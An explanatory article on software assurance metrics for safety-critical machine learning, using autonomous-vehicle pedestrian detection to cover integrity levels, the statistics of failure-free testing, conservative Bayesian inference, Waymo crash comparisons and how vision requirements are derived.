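# Software assurance metrics for safety-critical machine learning: the adversarial robustness of autonomous vehicle vision

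## What is an assurance metric?

An assurance metric is a number, calculated by a stated method, that serves as evidence that a system has some property, usually that it is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a self-driving car travelling at 50 km/h. The car covers about 14 metres per second and needs about 14 metres to stop when braking hard on a dry road, so the software has a little under two seconds to find the pedestrian in the camera's images and start braking. If it takes longer, she may die. Before the car goes on sale, somebody has to judge whether such failures will be rare enough, and assurance metrics are part of the evidence they use.

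Engineers call a system safety-critical if its failure can harm its users, the public or the environment. This definition comes from the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US expert committee's report on learned components in systems such as automated vehicles, medical robots and the power grid. Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a car failing to brake for someone in its path. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so engineers can compare a very rare reactor meltdown with fairly common car crashes. No system has zero risk, so the committee counts a system as safe when its risk is below a tolerable level. Setting that level is a job for regulators and the public as well as engineers.

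The car can fail for two different reasons. The ILO Encyclopaedia classes a worn-out memory chip as a random hardware failure, a physical fault that arises at an unpredictable moment. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification or design and appears under a particular combination of inputs or conditions. If the software fails to detect people who carry large umbrellas, for example, it will fail on the next such person too, and so will every other car that runs the same software. A second, identical computer protects the car against a failed chip but not against a systematic failure like this one.

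Assurance is justified confidence that a system has a stated property. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes all safety certification as the scrutiny of an argument, in which evidence about the system must justify claims about its safety. Some of the evidence concerns the product (test results, mathematical proofs) and some concerns how people built it (the developers' qualifications, the coding rules they followed). An assurance case, or safety case, is the whole argument written out for one particular system.

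### Four kinds of metric

The metrics of conventional software and systems fall roughly into four kinds: outcome, structure, proof and process.

Outcome metrics measure how often the failures that matter occur, usually as dangerous failures per hour of operation. Rushby reports that official guidance for airliners treats a figure of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour (one failure in a billion hours) as an aid to judging whether a catastrophic failure is improbable enough. Outcome metrics come closest to what a pedestrian would want to know, but they are the hardest to obtain because a good system rarely fails while it is being observed.

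Structural metrics measure how much of the software the tests have exercised. The simplest is the share of lines of code that ran at least once during testing. The aviation guidelines, DO-178C, are stricter for the most critical airborne software. As Goodloe explains in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, a NASA paper, the tests must make every decision in the code, and every condition within a decision, take each of its possible outcomes. If the code brakes when "an object is ahead and the car is moving", the tests must include cases where each of those two conditions is true and cases where it is false. Full coverage shows that the tests exercised all of the code, but the code may still be wrong.

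A proof covers every input in a stated range, whereas a test covers one. In Goodloe's form, an engineer states a starting condition ψ and a requirement φ, then proves that whenever the system runs from a state where ψ holds, it finishes in a state where φ holds. For a brake controller, φ might be that the pressure stays within a fixed limit at every speed. A proof by itself gives a yes or a no, but it becomes a metric when engineers report, for example, the share of requirements they have proved or the size of the input range that a proof covers.

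Process metrics record what work was done. DO-178B, the 1992 edition of the aviation guidelines, contains 66 objectives for documenting, reviewing and testing software. By Rushby's count, all 66 apply at the highest level of criticality, 65 at the next, then 57 and 28. For some objectives, people independent of the development team must do the work. A completed list is evidence that the software was built carefully. The link to accidents is based on experience, in which carefully built software has tended to fail less.

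### Integrity levels

An integrity level determines how much of this work a developer has to do. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. IEC (2022) defines safety integrity as the probability that a system performs its specified safety functions, so the levels have numerical targets. Critical railway signalling often has to meet SIL 4, for which Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, give a target of between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. They specify that this is a measure for random hardware failures.

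The car industry has its own scale, the automotive safety integrity level or ASIL, in the standard ISO 26262. It runs from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers take one hazard in one driving situation and grade three things:

- severity, meaning how badly people could be hurt;
- exposure, meaning how much of the time the car is in a situation where the hazard could arise;
- controllability, meaning how likely a typical driver is to prevent the injury.

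The worst grade on severity, exposure and controllability gives ASIL D, and improving any of them by one grade lowers the result by one level. Standard examples are loss of braking on all four wheels for D, loss on the rear wheels alone for C, and a failed tail light for A. A failure to brake for a pedestrian in a city scores high on severity and exposure. The controllability grade is better if an attentive driver can still step on the brake, but this improvement does not apply to a car with no driver.

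This grading happens before the software exists, so an ASIL is a requirement on the developers, not an observed failure rate. According to the IEC's explanation, reproduced in Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, developers can generally show numerically that they have met a target only for random hardware failures. Software needs a qualitative assessment because conventional reliability analysis of systematic behaviour is not widely accepted. Rajaram (2020), writing for the chipmaker Texas Instruments, notes that hardware failure figures therefore exclude systematic failures. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* (2022) explains that aviation also has no agreed method for calculating the failure rate of design errors, so the industry prescribes activities for finding and removing them.

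Rushby finds it odd that hazards are assigned tolerable rates of occurrence while the work at each level is all about correctness, since it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower rate of failure. He favours an answer other researchers had proposed a decade earlier, that extra assurance work raises the probability that the software is perfect, meaning it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs. That probability is a matter of judgement, but the historical record gave it some support, since when Rushby wrote investigators had attributed no crash in passenger service to software error. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 complicate that record, because the flight-control software responded to a faulty sensor reading by pushing the nose down, much as its designers had specified. Rushby had already observed that most software errors come from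 incorrect requirements, and checking code against its requirements does not catch those.

### From the camera to the brakes

Several stages lie between a car's camera and its brakes. The camera delivers an image as a grid of numbers that give the colour and brightness of each pixel. A neural network (the vision component) turns the grid into a list of boxes, each with a label such as "pedestrian" and a score. Tracking software links the boxes from one image to the next and estimates the pedestrian's position and speed. Planning software then chooses a path and a speed for the car, and control software converts the choice into brake pressure. Real cars have more branches. The typical architecture that the National Academies describe has eight separate vision components for different sensors and tasks. Their outputs go to a stage that fuses the data and to a module that maps the surroundings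 and locates the car in them.

With so many stages, an error by the network does not always cause a dangerous failure of the car. If the network misses the pedestrian in one image and detects her in the next, the tracker can usually estimate her position in the missed image. If the network misses her in fifty images in a row, the planner will not brake for her unless another sensor has detected her.

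The National Academies compare the 97.0 percent accuracy of a leading classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate of 10⁻⁹, which they call a common baseline for safety-critical systems. They conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot bridge the gap. That is probably right, but the two figures use different units. The classifier's 3 percent error rate is a share of photographs, whereas the 10⁻⁹ in the safety standards is a rate per hour. A network that processes 30 camera images a second has 108,000 chances to err every hour, and most errors would hurt nobody.

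### What a neural network learns

A programmer writing a pedestrian detector by hand would have to specify what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. Nobody knows how to do that well, because people crouch, push bicycles and stand half hidden behind vans. A neural network instead learns from labelled examples. It is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. People collect images and draw a labelled box around every pedestrian. A training program repeatedly runs the images through the network, computes a score for the errors (the loss) and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The resulting parameters give mostly right answers on the training images and, if the data were good enough, on similar new images. In Goodloe's phrase, "the data is the algorithm", since the finished code consists of multiplications and additions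 and contains no description of a pedestrian.

Training reinforces any pattern in the data that lowers the loss, including accidental ones. The National Academies cite a system that relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. A pedestrian detector might similarly come to depend on zebra crossings, and its developers could not discover this by reading its parameters.

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that the model gives a wrong output. In the National Academies' illustration, AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012, correctly labels a photograph of a school bus, but labels it an ostrich after a small change to the pixels that a human can't see. Training has in effect divided the space of possible images into regions, one for each label, and the attacker looks for a short way across the boundary. An image has so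 many pixels that tiny changes to many of them add up to a large change overall. Researchers have also fooled vision systems by putting stickers on real objects, so attackers don't need access to the image file.

Adversarial failures are systematic because the same altered image produces the same wrong label every time. How often they occur on the road depends on whether and how someone attacks the system. No amount of ordinary driving reveals that frequency, so a detector with an excellent record on normal streets may still be easy to fool.

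### What machine learning disturbs

Safety engineers normally work in a settled order, which the National Academies set out in eight steps. They identify the hazards, assess the risk of each, develop mitigations and write down safety requirements. They then design and build the system, check it against the requirements and its intended purpose, monitor and maintain it in service, and document all of this for certification. In a conventional project, an engineer can trace a piece of code back to a requirement and that requirement to a hazard.

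A learned vision component breaks this chain at the requirements. "Detect pedestrians" does not translate into a checkable statement about pixels, so the component has training examples instead of a written specification. This weakens the later steps. Testers can compare the network's answers with human labels on images kept out of training, which gives an error rate for images like those. That rate may be wrong for the road if the car meets conditions that the data covered poorly, a mismatch called distribution shift. Safety arguments also depend on the car staying within its operational design domain, the roads, weather and other conditions it was designed for, but the car may have to detect the weather using a camera and another learned model that makes its own errors. The car will also eventually meet something new on a city street. The committee proposes novelty detectors, but concedes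 that their validity depends on the training data varying in all the ways that matter, which nobody can check before deployment.

The four kinds of metric still have counterparts for a learned component, but each counterpart measures something rather different:

| Kind | Conventional brake controller | Learned pedestrian detector |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Dangerous failures per hour | Share of pedestrians missed in a set of labelled images |
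| Structure | Share of code decisions that the tests exercise | Share of the network's units that the tests activate |
| Proof | Brake pressure stays within its limit for all inputs | The label stays the same for all small changes to one image |
| Process | Objectives completed for the integrity level | Records of how people collected, labelled and checked the data |

The entry for proof explains much of the interest in adversarial robustness. Goodloe argues that assurance depends on what he calls actionable specifications, statements precise enough to check, and that researchers have very few of them for neural networks. Robustness to small changes is one. An engineer can specify an exact distance from a given image within which the label must not change, and automated tools can then try to prove that it does not, without anyone having to define a pedestrian. The property therefore does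 not require the label to be correct. A network that mistakes a pedestrian for a lamp post satisfies it if the label stays the same under every small change to the image.

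## Why calculate a failure rate, and how much testing does it take?

The main reason to calculate a failure rate is to compare it with another rate. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, gives the American road death rate for 2013 as 1.09 per 100 million miles. A regulator who knows the same figure for a driverless car can say whether the car is an improvement, but can't make that comparison from an assurance that the developers were careful.

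Designers can also use a failure rate for a whole system to set limits for its components. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) first set a target for the system, for example that it should be at least as safe as a human doing the same job. They then divide the target among the components with a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the component failures that could cause it. If a car may fail dangerously once in ten million hours, its designers might assign half of that rate to perception and divide the rest among planning, steering and brakes.

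Observation can show that a claimed failure rate is wrong. If a company claims less than one dangerous failure per million hours and its cars have three in their first 100,000 hours, the claim is almost certainly false. The same three failures would not disprove a claim that the company followed good practice.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, add that if engineers quantify the rest of a system's risk, it is unreasonable to exempt the software. They also defend the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour, though it can look absurdly strict. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has roughly a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure from a single system, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

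### Does software fail at random?

In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) reject most attempts to give software a failure rate, because software failures are systematic. The usual models treat each run of a program like a coin toss, with the same chance of failure every time, and Daniels and Tudor give several cases where this is false. A program that mishandles 29 February, started on 1 March 2016, would run correctly for 35,040 hours and then fail on 29 February 2020. Flaws also cluster, so one failure in a component makes others in the same component more likely.

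The usual reply is that the randomness comes from the world, not the program. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (NASA, 1993), agree that software is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification. But its inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so its errors do too. How often the detector that misses people with large umbrellas encounters such a person depends on the weather and on who is out walking. The failure rate therefore depends on both the software and its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it receives in use.

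Critics also worry that a precise-looking failure rate can rest on unchecked assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, mention practitioners they respect who consider such figures a waste of resources and a temptation to self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone writes it down. A calculation is useful if it shows that engineers have little reason for confidence in a system before it enters service.

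The reply seems right in principle, but Daniels and Tudor's practical conditions are harder to dismiss: the software must not change during the test, the operational profile must match the one in service, and somebody must notice and record every failure. Most statisticians would accept these conditions, so much of the disagreement is about whether a real project can meet them.

### The failure-free testing rule

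Suppose a car has an unknown probability p of a dangerous failure in each mile, the same for every mile and independent from one mile to the next. Its chance of completing one mile safely is 1 − p, so its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester wants n to be large enough that a car with failure rate p would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

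The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The same rule applies to hours, journeys or camera images.

The tester can then claim "95 percent confidence" that the failure rate is below p. This means that a car with a failure rate of p or higher would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that this car's rate has a 95 percent probability of being below p, because that probability also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

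If the tester allows one failure, she has to include the chance of exactly one. A car at the limit would have x = np failures on average. The condition becomes e⁻ˣ(1 + x) = 0.05, which gives x ≈ 4.74, so the test needs about 4.7/p miles. Allowing two failures raises this to about 6.3/p. She also has to choose the rule in advance. If she plans to require 3/p miles without a failure, and extends the test to 4.7/p only after seeing one, the probability that a car at the limit passes rises from 5 to about 7.6 percent.

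For a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the rule gives 3 billion failure-free hours. One machine running day and night would need about 340,000 years, and 10,000 machines would need 34 years. An annex of IEC 61508, which Daniels and Tudor reproduce, also gives 3 billion hours for SIL 4, and 4.6 billion hours for 99 percent confidence.

For road deaths, p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, so the rule requires 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving around the clock at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

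The leap-year program shows why test hours need to be independent. After 35,040 clean hours on one computer, the rule supports a claim of less than one failure per 11,680 hours. That claim is true as a long-run average, because the program fails about once every 35,000 hours. If a tester instead runs a thousand copies from 1 March 2017 to 28 February 2018, they accumulate 8.76 million clean hours. The rule then supports a claim of less than one failure per 2.9 million hours, which is wrong by a factor of more than 80. All the copies ran through the same 365 dates, so they provided far less information than 8.76 million independent hours would have. A similar problem arises when a thousand cars are tested in one city during one dry summer.

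### How soon testing runs out

A clean run is the cheapest possible test. Real fleets have crashes, and a regulator may want an estimate of the rate instead of an upper limit on it. Kalra and Paddock worked out the distances for three kinds of claim:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no worse than the human rate, after no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
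| Estimate of the rate is within 20% of the true value | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is lower than the human rate, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The figure of 8.8 billion miles is the distance over which about 96 deaths would be expected at the human rate. Estimating the rate to within 20 percent requires that many deaths, because (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96, where 1.96 is the usual multiplier for 95 percent confidence. The 11 billion miles in the last row give an 80 percent chance of detecting a real improvement of 20 percent, while 5 billion miles give only a 50 percent chance. A car that was 5 percent safer would need 215 billion miles, so small improvements in the death rate are in practice impossible to demonstrate by driving.

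Butler and Finelli considered whether debugging could shorten the wait. In a reliability growth model, programmers repair the flaw after each failure, and a statistician predicts the repaired program's reliability from the trend so far. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 between the first bug and the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight after 23 bugs. But the later bugs are so rare that finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs per second. For the six programs in the experiment, the corresponding times ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

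Testing faster than real time can help, but mostly for systems that receive inputs infrequently. By Butler and Finelli's figures, a program that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years of testing if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A flight controller receives ten or more inputs every second, so testers have little idle time to skip.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar limit by a different calculation. Suppose an observer starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t hours without a failure. The probability that it will run for at least s more hours without a failure is then t/(t + s). This is one half when s equals t, so the observer must see a billion hours without a failure to have even odds of a billion more.

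They then asked whether other evidence could fill the gap. If a development method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and the assessor began with no opinion of it, the expected chance of another success is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten still leave a one-in-twelve chance of failure. A mathematical proof applies to a model of the product and its surroundings, and the model may omit something important. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they judged that it falls well short of the extreme reliability targets. They concluded that no method existed for validating such targets in complex software, and that designers could try to avoid needing them. Under British nuclear guidelines, for instance, assessors could never assume a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, which led designers to add separate protection.

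In 2011 they still held this view, but cheaper computers had made it possible to simulate very large numbers of tests. The number of tests therefore mattered less than whether the simulator was faithful and whether the checking program could detect wrong answers. They also denied ever having set a universal limit such as 10⁻⁴. How much anyone can justifiably claim depends on the system and the evidence about it.

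### Conservative Bayesian inference

Given these results, the only way to shorten the test is to begin it with good reasons for confidence. In Bayesian statistics, the assessor represents these reasons as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with the test results. But hardly anyone can justify a complete distribution. When the test produces few failures or none, the conclusion depends heavily on details of the distribution that the assessor may have chosen for mathematical convenience.

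Zhao, Salako, Strigini and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, avoid this with a method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor has to state only two things. The first is her confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. For example, she might be 90 percent confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, which makes ε 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile. The second is a lower limit on the failure rate of any car, such as 10⁻¹⁵, which exists because tyres and engines sometimes fail.

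Infinitely many distributions are consistent with those two statements. The method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test and uses that confidence level. If the two statements are sound and failures occur independently from mile to mile at a constant rate, the assessor is entitled to at least that much confidence.

When there are no deaths, the worst distribution is simple. It places the probability θ exactly at the goal ε, and the remaining 1 − θ just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. By Bayes' theorem, the confidence C after n clean miles is

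C = θe^(−εn) / [θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

and setting C to 0.95 gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

When p is the human death rate and θ is 0.9, n is 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that the failure-free rule gives. When θ is 0.1, n is 476 million miles. The two methods give roughly the same n when θ is 0.5.

At θ = 0.95 the formula gives zero miles, because the assessor already has the confidence she wanted. The saving therefore comes from the prior belief, and the argument is only as good as the evidence for that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest relying on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The starting value of θ would be the fraction of similar past systems that turned out to be free of safety faults after similar verification. Such an estimate is plausible for an emergency-stop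 function but much harder to justify for a learned vision component, because engineers still cannot prove that such a design is correct.

The conservative method also requires many more miles after a death. To show a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles when the fleet has had one death, the 4.7/p rule requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method requires 3.88 billion, even with θ at 0.9. This is because, in the worst distribution, a car that meets the goal is now almost perfect, so a single death is strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. No amount of failure-free driving can support a claim better than ε either, since the assessor never stated a belief about lower rates. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the approach to tests in which one failure changes the chance that the next run also fails.

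### What driverless fleets have shown

Waymo's driverless taxis have now driven far enough for researchers to compare some outcomes with human driving. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023), of Waymo, analysed 7.14 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, up to October 2023. They found 0.41 crashes with a reported injury per million miles. That is only about three crashes, so the standard 95 percent interval is wide, from about 0.09 to 1.2 per million miles.

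By March 2026 the counts were much larger. Waymo publishes the number of crashes of each type beside the number it would expect from human drivers, and the table below shows a selection. The last column gives simple Poisson intervals, calculated from the rounded counts, that treat the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome and crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference, 95% interval |
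|---|---|---|---|
| Injury, at intersections between vehicles | 262 | 10 | 93 to 98% fewer |
| Injury, pedestrian | 66 | 5 | 82 to 98% fewer |
| Injury, cyclist | 46 | 7 | 69 to 94% fewer |
| Injury, front-to-rear between vehicles | 102 | 57 | 28 to 58% fewer |
| Airbag, single vehicle | 33 | 0 | at least 89% fewer |
| Airbag, head-on between vehicles | 7 | 6 | 69% fewer to 87% more |

Across the nine types of injury crash that Waymo lists, its cars had 111 crashes against about 645 expected, a reduction of 83 percent. They had 48 crashes in which an airbag went off, against about 270 expected. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large, so the statistical question looks settled for injury crashes as a whole, but it remains open for some types. For example, with six head-on crashes against seven expected, Waymo's cars could be much better than human drivers or considerably worse.

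The benchmark is a larger source of doubt. Human drivers don't report every crash, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that records miss about a quarter of injuries. The appropriate human rate also depends on which streets the fleet uses. To reverse the pedestrian result, a correction to the benchmark would have to lower the expected number from 66 to about 5. For front-to-rear crashes, a fall from 102 to 57 would remove the whole difference. Waymo calculates its own benchmark, although the crash data in the 2023 analysis came from reports that companies file with the US road safety agency.

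These counts don't show whether deaths have fallen. At the 2013 national rate of one death in about 92 million miles, human drivers would be expected to cause fewer than 0.1 deaths over the distance in the 2023 analysis. Deaths have probably fallen too, given the large falls in pedestrian and intersection injuries, but some failures might be so rare and severe that they would barely change the injury totals. A fleet would have to drive at least 275 million miles without a death to show, from deaths alone, that it is no worse than the national average. That average is also a poor comparison for city taxis, because it includes motorcycles, lorries and high-speed roads.

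Fleet figures describe whole vehicles, so they give no separate failure rate for the vision component. They exclude any miss by that component that another sensor compensates for.

### Updates and new cities

Mileage totals like these can combine many versions of the software. Zhao, Robu and Flynn (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, examined 51 months of Waymo's road tests and had to allow for updates during that period. But the failure-free rule assumes an unchanging product. Daniels and Tudor hold that any change restarts the count, unless the developers can justify keeping the earlier data. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also requires some road testing for every version.

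This strictness is justified because, as Littlewood and Strigini point out, there is no upper limit to the harm a bad fix can do. The latest version may be bad even if failures have been falling overall. Retraining is a particular problem because it can change every parameter in a neural network, so an engineer can't check only a few altered lines of code.

Discarding all the earlier mileage would be wasteful, though, if the new version is very similar to the old one. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculated how much of it an assessor can count toward the new version. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to reach 95 percent confidence that it is no worse than human drivers, given the strong prior belief described above. If the assessor is certain that its replacement, version B, is at least as safe as A, B needs no further driving. If she is 99 percent sure,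 B needs to drive about 19 million miles without a death. If she is 80 percent sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what A needed.

That last, seemingly paradoxical result arises because the 80 percent confidence concerns only how B compares with A. The assessor has not separately stated that B meets the engineering goal, and in the worst case A is excellent while the update has made B dangerous. Only miles driven by B can reduce that possibility, and a very long clean record for A makes it more prominent. In practice, careful evidence that an update did no harm may therefore be more useful than another hundred million miles on the old version.

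The same calculation applies when a company moves unchanged software to a new city, because a different operational profile can produce a different failure rate. For example, a detector might miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 in clear weather and 1 in 20 in heavy rain. It would then miss about 1.5 per 1,000 overall in a city where 1 percent of encounters happen in heavy rain, and about 11 per 1,000 in a city where 20 percent do.

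Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as combinations of rain, wind and time of day. They estimate the failure rate and its uncertainty separately for each situation, then weight the estimates by how often the situations occur. When they applied this to an object detector trained on driving images, they found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall failure probability had hidden. A company moving to a wetter city could recalculate using the new weather frequencies, but its estimate for heavy rain would still be limited by how much heavy rain the data contained.

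## What must a vehicle's vision component achieve?

Engineers need a requirement for the vision component itself, because a failure rate for the whole car doesn't specify how good that component has to be. They derive the requirement from the harm the car could do and state it in quantities that a tester can measure from images.

### From a hazard to a requirement

One hazard is that the car fails to brake for a pedestrian in its path. The corresponding safety goal applies to the whole car, for example that it stops before reaching any pedestrian it is physically able to stop for. Engineers assign this goal a tolerable failure rate. Under the allocation used earlier, the rate is one failure in ten million hours and perception gets half of it, so perception may cause 5 × 10⁻⁸ failures per hour.

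Someone who tests a detector on images can't use a rate per hour, so the engineer converts it to a probability per encounter. Suppose the car meets a pedestrian whom it would hit without braking once every ten hours, or 0.1 times per hour. The tolerable probability of missing her is then

5 × 10⁻⁸ / 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or one in two million encounters. By the failure-free rule, a tester would need six million encounters without a miss to support this figure with 95 percent confidence.

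These inputs are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them. A car in a city centre might have ten times as many encounters, and would then need a detector that fails a tenth as often per encounter to achieve the same hourly failure rate. Engineers can relax the requirement if a radar would also find the pedestrian and doesn't tend to fail when the camera does.

Braking for nothing is also a hazard, because the car behind may not stop in time. Unnecessary braking needs its own limit, which conflicts with the limit on missed pedestrians because the car acts only on boxes that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more pedestrians, but it also makes the car brake for more shadows and traffic cones.

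### What counts as a pedestrian?

The requirement to miss no more than one pedestrian in two million depends on what "pedestrian" means. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. This definition is sensible, but it leaves out a woman on the kerb who is about to step off and is unclear about a child with one foot on a scooter, both of whom the public expects the car to avoid.

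Safety researchers use the term "semantic gap" for the difference between what people expect of safe driving and what engineers specify. People have never fully spelled out their expectations, engineers can turn only some of them into technical requirements, and streets are too varied for a complete list of cases. A learned component widens the gap because it has no written specification. The gap also makes it harder to decide who is legally responsible for a crash, such as when a car hits a child on a scooter and nobody had specified how it should treat one.

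In practice, engineers simplify what the vision component must achieve. Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020), in *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, treat anyone within one metre of a crossing as intending to cross, and assume that nobody steps into the road anywhere else. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), the safety case for the experimental emergency-braking system SMIRK, covers only upright pedestrians, not someone who has fallen over in the road. These choices are reasonable in a demonstration, but they would need a much stronger defence in a car on sale.

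### Perception as measurement

What counts as "missing" a pedestrian is also unclear. A detector can find her but place her two metres from her true position, or report that she is standing still when she is walking. Czarnecki and Salay suggest treating perception as measurement. The international guide to measurement uncertainty classes accuracy as a qualitative idea, because nobody knows the true value of what they are measuring. But engineers can estimate uncertainty, the spread of values that the evidence reasonably allows.

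A vision component might assign a probability of 0.7 that a pedestrian is standing still, 0.25 that she is walking towards the road and 0.05 that she is walking away. This spread is the perceptual uncertainty. If the component outputs only the most likely possibility, engineers have to infer the spread from test results and whatever else they know about the system. A safety requirement lists the facts the car must establish and, for each driving situation, the distance, the time allowed and the largest acceptable uncertainty. These facts would include the presence of a large pothole but not slight roughness, which matters only for comfort.

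On this view, accuracy on a test set is one piece of evidence about uncertainty in use. Czarnecki and Salay list seven sources of uncertainty, all of which could affect our pedestrian. The developers may not have agreed on what a pedestrian is. The training data may contain nobody like her. A parked van may hide her legs, or the camera may have too few pixels to show her clearly. The people who labelled the data may have made mistakes, the network may have learned the wrong pattern, and the street may differ from those in the data. The list is a good guide to what a test score leaves out, but Czarnecki and Salay leave measuring these factors to later work and give no formula for combining them into the single bound that a requirement needs.

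### Thirteen frames

The braking distance determines how long the component has to find a pedestrian. Take again the pedestrian who appears 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. If the car takes 0.5 seconds to react to a detection and then brakes at 7 m/s², it needs

13.9 × 0.5 + 13.9² / (2 × 7) ≈ 7 + 14 = 21 metres

to stop. It covers the other 19 metres in about 1.4 seconds. At 10 images per second, the vision component has 13 frames in which to detect her.

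If the vision component misses a pedestrian in each frame with probability 0.1, independently of the other frames, it misses her in all 13 frames with probability 0.1¹³ = 10⁻¹³, far below the tolerable one in two million. Even if the tracking software waits for three detections before it reports a pedestrian, the probability of failure is only about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Now suppose that the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in every frame because of something that lasts throughout the approach, such as a large umbrella she is carrying. The probability of missing a pedestrian is then at least 10⁻³, which is ten billion times higher than before and 2,000 times the tolerable figure, even though the share of frames with a miss has risen only from 10.0 to 10.1 percent. The umbrella is a realistic example, because when Gauerhof and colleagues checked JAAD, a public collection of driving videos, for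 use on British roads, they found nobody in it with an umbrella or a waterproof jacket.

Per-frame accuracy can rank two detectors in the wrong order. Suppose detector A misses 20 percent of frames at random, while detector B misses only 0.1 percent, made up of every frame of one pedestrian in 1,000. B is more accurate per frame, at 99.9 percent against 80 percent. But A misses all 13 of a pedestrian's frames with probability 8 × 10⁻¹⁰, so B completely misses over a million times as many pedestrians.

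Mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for object detectors, has the same weakness. A detection counts as correct if its box overlaps the hand-drawn box closely enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union (the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover), and a common minimum is 0.5. The tester varies the detector's confidence threshold and calculates precision (the share of detections that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found) at each setting. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all object classes.

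This calculation ignores which frames show the same person, how far away that person is and whether the car is heading towards them. Missing a pedestrian at 15 metres lowers the score no more than missing one on a distant pavement. Harmless errors also lower the score. In SMIRK's tests, most of the false detections left after filtering were distant children whose bounding boxes fitted too loosely, and braking for them would have been correct.

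### Weighting errors by their consequences

The simplest remedy is to count only the errors that could matter. SMIRK's detection requirements apply to objects with a time to collision below four seconds, where time to collision is the distance to the object divided by the closing speed. Our pedestrian at 40 metres is 2.9 seconds away, so a miss would count. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre range in most of its requirements. This filter assumes that everyone keeps their current speed and direction, so a child on the pavement doesn't count until she runs into the road.

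Testers can also report results separately by pedestrians' size in the image, which is a rough substitute for distance. Gauerhof and colleagues used the log-average miss rate, which averages the share of pedestrians missed over a range of false-alarm rates. Their detector scored 29 percent for all pedestrians taller than 50 pixels. The rate was 7 percent for unobstructed pedestrians between 200 and 400 pixels tall, but 47 percent for those between 50 and 75 pixels, generally the furthest away. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks* sorts detection errors into categories and uses them to build a filtered version of the log-average miss rate.

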